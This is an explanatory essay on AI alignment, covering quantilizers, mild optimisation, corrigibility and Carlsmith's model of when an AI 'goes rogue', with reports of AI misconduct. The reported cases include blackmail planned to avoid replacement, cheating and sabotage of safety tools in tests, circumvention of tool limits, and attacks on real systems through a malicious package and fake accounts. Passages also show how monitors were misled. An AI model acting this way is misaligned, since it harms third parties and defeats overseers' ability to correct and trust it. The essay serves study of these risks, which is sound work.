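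Even a weak wrong value can dominate an AI's choices if it is easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI cares about a picture of a diamond only 2% as much as a real diamond, but can make a thousand pictures with the resources needed for one diamond. If it simply adds up what it cares about, the thousand pictures are worth twenty times as much to it as the diamond. Turner's candy lover doesn't add things up like this, so a values-executing agent might behave better. But nobody knows what an agent with enormous power would choose under such a collection of influences.

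An agent with the wrong values would also compete with people for resources, as Shah pointed out. Turner agrees that a superintelligent AI that cared about paperclips and not about people would kill everyone, but he regards this as a separate problem from fooling a grader. He is right, but avoiding only one of these two fatal problems doesn't make a design safe.

Charles Foster, who had helped Turner with drafts, defended the proposal by arguing that it needs fewer things to go right. Designers who use a grader must get the AI to want high grades and also build a grader that it can't fool, while designers who instil values only have to get it to want the right thing. Shah replied that building a reliable grader and rewarding the right behaviour in training both depend on telling good plans from bad ones, so designers who can do one can also do the other.

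If the two tasks were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, the grader design would work 25% of the time and the values design 50%. If both tasks succeed whenever people can judge plans well enough, the two designs are equally likely to work. The real odds are probably somewhere in between. Foster eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better, though he still preferred the values design. He argued that an AI that wants high grades is safe only as long as somebody keeps it from cheating, because the AI has no wish to be restrained.

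Shah leaned slightly towards graders, partly because people don't yet know what they want. A grader can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people decide whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, whereas designers who instil a value have to choose between them first. He also thought a good grader would examine the AI's reasoning as well as the finished plan. If the plan is to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the sequence alone may not reveal its purpose.

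Turner's best reply, and the strongest reason to prefer his design, is that people would have to judge far less. To instil a value, they need to reward the right things in the situations that come up in training, until the AI is clever enough to protect the value on its own. That might take a million judgements, compared with the 100 billion billion plans in the example of the mother.

It doesn't fully answer Shah, because people who mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones may make that mistake in all million judgements. Another critic pointed out that even small slips, such as showing the AI some fake diamonds, could gradually shift what it values. Once the AI was clever enough to protect its values, it would protect the wrong ones as carefully as it would have protected the right ones. Turner proposes taking an AI that has already learned about the world and rewarding it for collecting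 diamonds. He admits that this leaves real questions open, and nobody has shown that it would reliably produce the value its designers intended.

### Which child do people resemble?

Turner thinks people are like the child who values hard work, and in much of life they are. Keen gardeners want their roses to grow and would not want a drug that only made them believe the roses were growing. Most people likewise say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine.

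But people often behave like the second child too, especially at school, where Turner set his example. Many students memorise what the examiner is likely to ask and forget it a week later, and some cheat. Turner discusses a mild case with two students. One cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks. The other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a few quizzes because of an absorbing physics book. He expects both to get good grades and learn a lot. That seems right for students who care about both grades and learning and have only a few tricks available, but less likely for a student who cares only about the grade and knows how to get the exam paper beforehand.

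The same person can resemble either child, depending on what others reward. The English hospital managers and Chinese officials who manipulated their figures may have done so to protect their jobs, without valuing a good rating for its own sake. Someone with decent values may start deceiving the grader if enough depends on the grade, and an AI might do the same if it expected its trainers to change or replace it after a bad result.

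Parents face a version of this problem when they praise a child for working hard. The child may learn to enjoy the work or the praise, and most children probably learn some of each. In Turner's story, the mother can't tell from watching her son do his homework whether he values hard work or being judged hard-working. She could find out by seeing what he does when he has a chance to fool her, but by the time he is clever enough to fool her reliably, she may not notice.

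## Machines built to optimise as moderately as people do

Since the mother can't tell what her son values, she might at least want him not to pursue anything too hard. If people with imperfect goals are fairly safe because they consider few plans and settle for ordinary ones, designers could likewise build that moderation into an AI in case they get its goal slightly wrong. This mild optimisation should make extreme plans unlikely even if the AI doesn't see the danger in them, whereas Turner's reflective agent avoids such plans only if it does.

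### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described a kind of moderation he called satisficing. A satisficer decides what level is acceptable and stops searching when an option reaches it. For example, someone who needs a two-bedroom flat for £1,000 a month might take the first one they see, without checking for a better one.

Satisficing limits an agent's search only if the agent can reach the level it counts as good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that an agent whose level is too high never stops exploring. People looking for a home usually lower their standards after enough disappointing viewings, but an AI that didn't lower its standards would go on searching indefinitely.

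Even with an attainable target, a satisficer may choose a terrible plan, because it accepts any plan that meets it. If you ask it to earn at least £1,000 on the stock market, it could build a second AI that earns as much money as possible, since that would easily meet the target.

### Choosing from the plans a person might make

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a more precise limit in a 2016 paper. Her "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts with the plans a person might make and how likely a person is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, favouring those a person is more likely to choose.

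If the goal is to make money on the stock market and the most profitable plan would crash it, a maximiser will crash it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will usually act as a very good investor would, because very few people would plan a crash.

We can calculate how much protection this gives. Suppose there are 1,000 plans and a person is equally likely to choose any of them. The quantilizer keeps the best ten and chooses each of these one time in ten, which is 100 times as often as a person would. In general, throwing away the other plans makes a remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely. If D(a) is the chance that a person chooses plan a, Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer does, and c(a) is the harm that the proxy overlooks, then

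Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and therefore Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

So as long as c(a) is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the human plans, however bad the proxy is.

If people would choose a particular disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000. A maximiser will choose it every time if the plan has the highest score. But once in 10,000 is still too often for an agent that makes many decisions. The table assumes that the quantilizer chooses the disastrous plan as often as the limit allows, and that the scores of human plans follow a normal distribution.

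| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the average human plan | Chance of disaster per choice | Chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the risk per choice tenfold but improves the score by less than the previous cut did, which is a reason not to make q very small. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A developer who had seen only the improvements would be tempted to keep lowering it.

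### Plans with many steps

The risk can grow much faster if a quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and a person would independently take each one once in a thousand times. A person would then take all three once in a billion times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take each step one time in ten, and so take all three once in a thousand times, which is a million times as often as a person would.

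If the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once, the limit is 100 times the human rate, or once in 10 million. But this makes it less capable, because few people do every step of a long task unusually well. For a task with twenty steps whose scores vary independently and by the same amount, choosing from the top 1% of whole plans raises the total score only 22% as much as choosing each step from its top 1%.

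### Three games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately bad proxies. In one game, a car was supposed to reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the maximiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely.

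The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing and did better than the maximisers by the true standard in all three games. But most of this benefit seems to have come from copying people. Only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did much better than a program that simply imitated the players, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Carey also showed that Taylor's guarantee can fail if the proxy overlooks benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1% of human plans do 100 units of hidden harm, another 1% do 100 units of hidden good, and the rest have no hidden effects. The hidden effects of human plans then average zero. But if the harmful plans have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one every time. Taylor's limit still holds for the harms alone, but it doesn't cover the benefits that the quantilizer has lost. If hidden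 harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

*When to use quantilization* argues that this is probably the realistic case for an AI with wide responsibilities, because its actions could have far-reaching effects of both kinds. The essay presents quantilization as more promising for tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough and people's own plans already avoid whatever harms the proxy misses.

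### Are human plans safe?

A milder search reduces the optimiser's curse but doesn't remove it. Suppose the winner of the raffle with a thousand widgets picks at random from the ten prizes that look best. They will expect a widget to be worth about 11.6 instead of 14, but they will still nearly always get a widget that is really worth 1.

A quantilizer is safer than this winner only if its options are safer. *Embedded Agency* compares those options to a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. If you choose at random, you are very likely to be fine, even though you can't vouch for any particular apple, but someone has to supply a heap that is mostly good.

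Human plans aren't always safe, as the Great Leap Forward shows. If one human plan in a thousand is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a disastrous plan one time in ten. Designers could use only the plans of careful people, but it would be hard to check that these were safe enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million is disastrous, they would need to examine about three million plans and find no disasters.

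Some plans are also safe only because a person carries them out. Someone who decides to phone every possible customer will give up after a few dozen calls, but a machine could make millions. Designers would therefore need to know what people would plan if they had the machine's abilities, but nobody has a record of that.

Basing a quantilizer on human plans might also fail to stop it from handing its task to a maximiser. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if people would find it bizarre. That assumption was reasonable in 2015, but it weakens as people get used to handing their work to AI agents.

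### Tasks that nobody can do

The limit on how often a quantilizer chooses disastrous plans also applies to brilliant ones. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans medical researchers might make would cure a certain cancer. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in 10 million times. To choose such a plan half the time, it would need a q of about two in a billion. The guarantee would then be useless, because it would allow the quantilizer to choose a one-in-a-million disaster every time.

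One reply is that people also achieve things that no single person could plan. A large research project consists of many smaller tasks, each of which an unusually good expert could do. Designers could give a quantilizer these tasks one at a time, with people checking the results in between. But each choice the quantilizer makes carries some risk, and the risk adds up over many tasks unless the checks catch the dangerous choices.

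Taylor also suggested a version that would limit its impact only in a specified area. The designers could then let it optimise harder elsewhere, but they would have to know in advance where the dangers were.

### What moderation costs

Even if mild optimisation works, developers may not use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would perform significantly worse because they limit all of an AI's planning, including the harmless parts. It says they are probably not worth this loss in performance. *MONA* (2025) says it is also hard to judge what counts as good enough.

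A company that accepted this drop in performance might lose customers to one that didn't. The table suggests the drop could be small, since the score rises slowly as q falls. But if a few rare plans are vastly better than the rest, as in drug discovery or share trading, a competitor that searches harder could easily win. A company could reserve mild optimisation for tasks where a disaster is possible, and governments could require everyone to use it for those tasks. This rule would be difficult to enforce, because an outsider can't easily see how hard a system is searching.

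Developers can already limit optimisation in language models by generating N answers and using the one that another program rates highest. This makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, so generating a hundred answers gives the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that this method gets nearly the highest rating possible for a given amount of change from the original model. Moderation therefore doesn't have to give up much of the benefit of optimising, although generating a hundred answers takes about a hundred times as much computation as generating one.

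Another method penalises an AI for behaving differently from a trusted system. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this in five simulated environments, including one about controlling blood glucose. Comparing the situations the AI brought about worked better than comparing its individual actions. This makes sense for glucose, because the patient's health depends on the glucose level, not on whether each dose looks normal. But *MONA* points out that distance from a trusted system may have little to do with risk, since a large change can be harmless and a small one fatal.

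*MONA* limits how far ahead an AI learns to plan. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If its reward depends on passing the tests, it may learn to write easy ones. With *MONA*, the overseer rewards the tests for looking useful, regardless of whether the program later passes them, so the AI has no reason to prepare a trick several steps in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this prevented such tricks in experiments with language models. However, *MONA* may also stop an AI from learning good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

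### Goals that are satisfied, as hunger is

People are also moderate because they stop wanting more of many things once they have enough, and too much of some things, such as food, makes them ill. Biologists call the tendency to keep such things within a healthy range homeostasis.

A designer can copy this moderation by giving an AI a target level and penalising it for going above the target as well as below. For example, the score could be −(level − 100)². A level of 90 or 110 scores −100, and a level of 10,000 scores about −98 million. Even a perfect maximiser would have no reason to push the level far above 100.

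However, it might still do too much to make sure it stayed at 100. If it had a 99% chance of having enough food tomorrow, it could guard the store to raise the chance to 99.9%, then build a wall to raise it further. Most people stop worrying about having enough food long before that. A safe design would therefore need to limit how much certainty the AI pursues, as well as how much food.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could pursue limited goals. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, performed simple tasks lasting 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current levels and its latest reward, then chose how much to consume.

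Both models usually succeeded when they had to keep one randomly fluctuating level near a target, but they often failed when they had two such levels to manage. In one run, GPT-4o-mini started well but then consumed more and more of one resource. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the level was nearly 11,000 above its target of 100.

In another task, the models had to divide ten units between two goals at each step, and each extra unit towards a goal was worth less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the same goal. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the goals helped, but they still sometimes failed.

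Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that training may have taught the models to add up rewards as if every unit were worth the same. Giving ten units to one goal is then as good as giving five to each of two goals. If the value of each goal is instead the square root of its units, the even split is worth about 4.5 and giving all ten to one goal is worth about 3.2. The researchers think training with such diminishing returns would encourage balance.

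They also suggest that the models were copying their own recent behaviour. This fits the most extreme run well, because the amount GPT-4o-mini consumed nearly always rose by exactly five from one large helping to the next. The model also had feedback showing that its rewards were getting worse. An agent trying to maximise those rewards would have stopped, so this looks more like a failure to pursue a limited goal than strong optimisation.

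The experiments show that giving a model a limited goal doesn't ensure that it behaves moderately. But they don't show how common these failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples and no overall scores. Both models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

A 2026 proposal compares an AI's unintended goals to hunger. Hunger doesn't make someone a bad person, but almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, so a sensible society makes sure people can get food honestly. Similarly, if training accidentally gives an AI a desire for high marks, its developers could give it high marks unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

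Suppose the AI values a guaranteed mark so highly that it won't risk losing it for anything with more than a 1% chance of failure. If it fully trusts its developers to keep their promise, it will try to seize power only if it is more than 99% sure of succeeding. If it thinks there is a 5% chance they will break it, the threshold falls to about 94%. The developers' honesty therefore affects how safe they are.

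The arrangement might also improve work that people can't check. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less likely to if it can steal from an open bag. An AI that cares about marks is similarly tempted to cheat on research that nobody can judge properly. If it will get the marks anyway, it has less reason to cheat, and any real wish to help will have more influence. But it might also become lazy, and developers would have to test for that.

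The proposal could backfire if the AI also has a desire that can't be satisfied with few resources, such as a desire for power. Once it has the marks it wants, it can focus entirely on gaining power, like the ruler who looks after a happy family and then fills the universe with cathedrals. Developers would first need to rule out such desires, which is harder than finding desires that take few resources to satisfy.

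Even finding the desires that are easy to satisfy may be difficult. The proposal's author twice offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of something easy to provide that it wanted for itself. It generally denied having preferences, though it reluctantly chose the donation once. It may have had no such desires, or it may have learned that admitting to them looks bad.

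The author doesn't expect the arrangement to work indefinitely. A vastly more powerful AI could be almost certain of succeeding if it tried to take control, and might then have no reason to rely on anyone else for its marks.

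## Language models trained on human writing

Most of the AI systems now in use are language models. Nobody designed these systems to stop at a modest target or to choose among the plans a person might make. Language models learn in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Its developers then train it further, rewarding it for answers that people like and for completing tasks such as repairing software. The model has already learned from a great deal of writing about honesty and cheating before anyone rewards it for either.

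### Knowing what honesty is

An agent can't aim at something it has no concept of. Ancient people had no concept of fitness, but a language model has to understand words like "helpful" and "honest" early in its training. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that these concepts are therefore more likely to shape the model's motivations. He also considers it significant that fairly basic training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, even in situations somewhat unlike those in their training.

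But someone can understand an idea without being moved by it, as a con artist understands honesty. Some models recognise a rule and then break it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised concerns about forbidden actions during a security test and then carried them out. According to its developer, Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called price-fixing unethical.

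Human writing also contains plenty of bad motives for a model to copy. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that the company would soon replace it and that the chief technology officer was having an affair, and it planned to use the affair for blackmail. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that they labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traces Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

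Desperation and blackmail are familiar human failings, so a model can resemble people without being safe. Carlsmith uses "human-like" narrowly, to describe motives built from concepts that people share. An AI that wanted only paperclips, as we understand paperclips, would have a human-like motive in this sense.

Joe Carlsmith still suspects that many motives inside today's models are strange. In a December 2025 talk about his essay, he read out the private reasoning of a model that was deciding whether to cheat. The model kept repeating odd phrases such as "disclaim marinade". He thought it was fair to get the impression of an alien mind that might betray you, though he wasn't sure how to interpret the reasoning.

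### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think this strangeness makes superintelligent AI dangerous. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, training gives an AI a mix of odd desires that happened to earn high rewards, so the world it would like best is worthless to people. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile enough for this to be a disaster. But he thinks the argument is about what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people trust to shape the future without human correction. It needs almost exactly the right values because nobody can fix its mistakes. Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take control and refuse to let anyone switch it off, though it would use its power well.

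Carlsmith wants developers to aim for corrigible AI, which follows instructions, accepts correction, including retraining, and passes up opportunities to escape or take over, even if its values are imperfect. The world it would rank highest might still be worthless to people, but that would matter much less if the AI never tried to create it.

A corrigible AI doesn't have to do everything its owners say. In his talk, Carlsmith suggested that it could act like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something terrible but not trying to stop people from retraining or replacing it.

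People aren't fully corrigible, since they resist death and brainwashing, and few of us would trust another person as a sovereign. Yet most people are safe to live alongside. Carlsmith thinks there may be other ways to be safe, such as being law-abiding and cooperative. The human example supports this for agents with roughly human power, since courts and neighbours can usually respond when someone stops cooperating.

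### What would make an AI rebel

Carlsmith calls it "going rogue" when an AI seeks power or escapes correction against its instructions. He thinks four factors in its motivation determine whether it will:

- satisfaction, or how happy it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes the actions it would have to take;
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt;
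- ambition, or how much it wants the power it could gain.

A simple calculation shows how these factors work together. Let S be the value the AI places on its best obedient option, G the value of gaining power, L the value of trying and failing, and I its dislike of the actions involved. If p is its chance of success, it will try when

pG + (1 − p)L − I > S.

Suppose S is 80, G is 100, L is 0 and I is 10. The table shows what happens if we change one number at a time.

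| Change | Chance of success the AI needs before it will try |
|---|---|
| None | More than 90% |
| More satisfaction (S = 88) | More than 98% |
| More failure aversion (L = −100) | More than 95% |
| More inhibition (I = 30) | It never tries |
| Less ambition (G = 85) | It never tries |

An aversion to failure won't restrain an AI that is certain to succeed. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have such an AI in mind. They argue that if an AI has many desires, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting slightly more isn't enough to make an AI rebel if it dislikes the means or might fail. Developers can also make failure more likely by restricting what the AI can do.

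This reply works best for AI systems of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith hopes will help people make the next generation safe. It also partly supports the sceptics, because if an AI behaves well partly because people can stop it, its motives explain only part of its good behaviour.

### Judging actions as well as outcomes

Carlsmith expects much of the necessary inhibition to come from motives about the kind of action taken. A consequentialist motivation aims at outcomes, so someone who wants there to be fewer lies might tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who refuses to lie won't tell it, even if being honest now means they will tell five lies later. Similarly, a corrigible AI would choose actions that follow its instructions, so it would obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

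Carlsmith thinks small errors are less dangerous in motives of this kind. He imagines two AI systems, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the cases that arise. Two honest people can usually trust each other, even though their ideas of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases.

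Carlsmith thinks refusing to go rogue is more like recognising cats than like finding the most catlike image possible. An image classifier can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do. Yet it may identify nearly all ordinary cats correctly, including ones unlike those it was trained on. Finding the most catlike image is harder, because the search favours any image that the classifier wrongly rates as very catlike. He reasons that an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, without looking for the most honest action possible.

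Suppose an AI's idea of honesty is wrong about one plan in a million, counting it as honest when it isn't. If the AI considers plans at random, it will rarely come across that one. But if it is searching for a way to achieve a difficult goal, and dishonesty would help, that plan may be the best one it can find that still counts as honest. The advantage therefore shrinks when the AI also has a goal about outcomes that it pursues very hard.

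### A permitted route to the same end

Carlsmith admits that some AI systems will need such goals. For example, customers will want an AI that can earn money over ten years while obeying the law and letting them change its instructions. The AI will then have a reason to look for gaps in the rules. If it won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. AI safety researchers call this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbour".

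The danger depends on how many routes to power the AI has. Suppose its rules have a 2% chance of failing to block any particular route, independently of the others. The chance that they block every route is about 90% with five routes, but under 2% with two hundred. The failures may not be independent, because a general aversion to taking power could block many routes at once. For that to work, though, the AI would have to recognise an unfamiliar route as a way of taking power.

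Current models already do something similar on a small scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Claude also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. These cases support the worry that an agent blocked in one way will look for another, though they don't suggest that Claude wanted power.

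An AI that dislikes lying only slightly may lie when enough depends on it, but one whose rule against lying outweighs everything else may spend all its effort making sure that nothing it says could count as a lie. Carlsmith thinks developers should give such rules a large but limited weight, and they will have to judge how large. They also need to make sure that an AI that won't lie doesn't build another AI to lie for it.

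Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that corrigible AI is a better goal for now than sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, because its intelligence would give it many new options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, and then test it at that level before giving it more freedom. Developers could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so it couldn't tell which cases people were checking.

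One of Carlsmith's readers thought the human comparison makes rules look easier to instil than they are. People often refuse to lie because they want to think well of themselves, a motive Byrnes traces to Approval Reward. The reader expected companies to train AI systems mainly to get results, so the systems would care mostly about their tasks and only superficially about rules. If so, a language model could describe human morality perfectly and still treat it as an obstacle to its task.

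Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and says it gives only his own views, doesn't think these problems are solved. An AI might also fake good behaviour until it had a real chance to seize power, and strange motives would make its behaviour harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems cleverer than people to refuse power if nobody understands why they would. His main complaint is that nobody has given a good argument that *corrigibility* is fragile, meaning that a slightly flawed disposition to accept correction would probably lead to a catastrophe.

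### Cheating on tests

Tests of current models show how reliably they follow rules when breaking them would help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network. The rules limited what the models could attack, and nobody prompted them to break the rules. A separate language model then checked the record of each attempt for cheating.

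AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for the answer, while others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the software that ran the test. One task was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alarm. When AISI later asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

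AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and concluded that training has a large effect. This supports the hopeful conclusion, because greater ability doesn't seem to make a model with flawed goals break rules more often. But more capable models may hide their cheating better, and the monitoring program may have missed some attempts. AISI also notes that cheating could become more harmful even if it stayed equally common.

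AISI found that the methods of cheating varied widely between models, and a model sometimes tried more than one in a single attempt. Even rare cheating adds up over many tasks. For example, if a model cheated in 1% of tasks, it would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks.

People disagree about how reassuring a model's good behaviour should be. Carlsmith complains that many pessimists treat each alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy. One reader answered that an AI that wanted only reward would also behave well while people could control it, and would stop when it became clever enough to escape. If that is right, a weak model would behave well whether alignment was easy or hard. Bad behaviour is more informative, because it shows that the model's motives don't reliably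 prevent harm even when people can still correct it.

### Attacks on real systems

Accidents in 2026 gave models more power than their developers intended. In security exercises, Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network and were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which the models got into other organisations' real systems.

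The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It found a disposable email address, opened an account on the public site from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. Mythos 5 then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. The task seems to have distorted the model's judgement, much as wanting something can distort a person's.

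The other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done. This supports Carlsmith's view that current models don't seek power for strange purposes of their own. In his terms, they seem to have had little ambition but not enough inhibition. The incidents also support the sceptics, because an internet connection was all it took for an exercise to become an attack on real companies. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the network had been closed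 as planned.

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in another AISI security exercise, in which it was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

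Newer models did better, but it isn't clear why. In an Anthropic simulation with features of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a closer re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. Better training would support the hopeful conclusion, but if the models are just noticing the tests, the results are weak evidence of what they would do with real power.

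The incidents also show a weakness in having one AI check another. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's conclusion that nothing real was at stake. Turner had warned that an agent that wants a high grade will look for ways to fool its grader, but this model had apparently accepted the false conclusion itself and misled the monitors without trying to.

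Some tests have found models acting on motives of their own. In simulations that Anthropic published in July 2026, models went against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. The behaviour included altering records and hiding a change to a program. Researchers choose case studies because something interesting happens in them, so these simulations don't show how common the behaviour is.

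### When training rewards cheating

If a training exercise has a loophole, a model that finds it will earn a high reward for cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking. This would be a fairly small problem if the model learned only to exploit that kind of loophole.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks leads a model to misbehave in other ways. Researchers took a model that had finished pre-training, told it about some ways to cheat, and trained it on real programming exercises where those methods worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code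 for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when working on tasks by itself. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what kind of person cheats. Cheating against the rules therefore led it to act like a dishonest person in other ways too, whereas cheating with permission was like bluffing in poker, which isn't a sign of bad character. If so, Carlsmith is right that human concepts shape the goals models develop, but those concepts can spread a flaw to other behaviour as well as contain it.

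The study supports the sceptics' fear that a small mistake in training can have large effects. But it also suggests that such effects need not be permanent or mysterious, because researchers found the problem in a model they could still study and found a way to reduce it. When Anthropic investigated the 2026 incidents, it likewise found that adding more exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5. However, it never found a single cause of that reasoning, and its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

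### Why the risk was low

The most direct evidence on whether current models are safe because of good motives or because they are weak comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because their training or the company's safeguards were good enough.

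This strongly supports the conclusion that such systems are safe only while they are weak, though the review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't remove anything. Jurkovic and colleagues considered the report far from sufficient to rule out dangerous motives, but they didn't conclude that the models' motives were bad. Their review is compatible with Carlsmith's hope but isn't evidence for it.

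Anthropic's own argument also relies partly on its models being weak. Its *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, and it lists the possibility that this is wrong among its main limitations. It also argues that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of the year's security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

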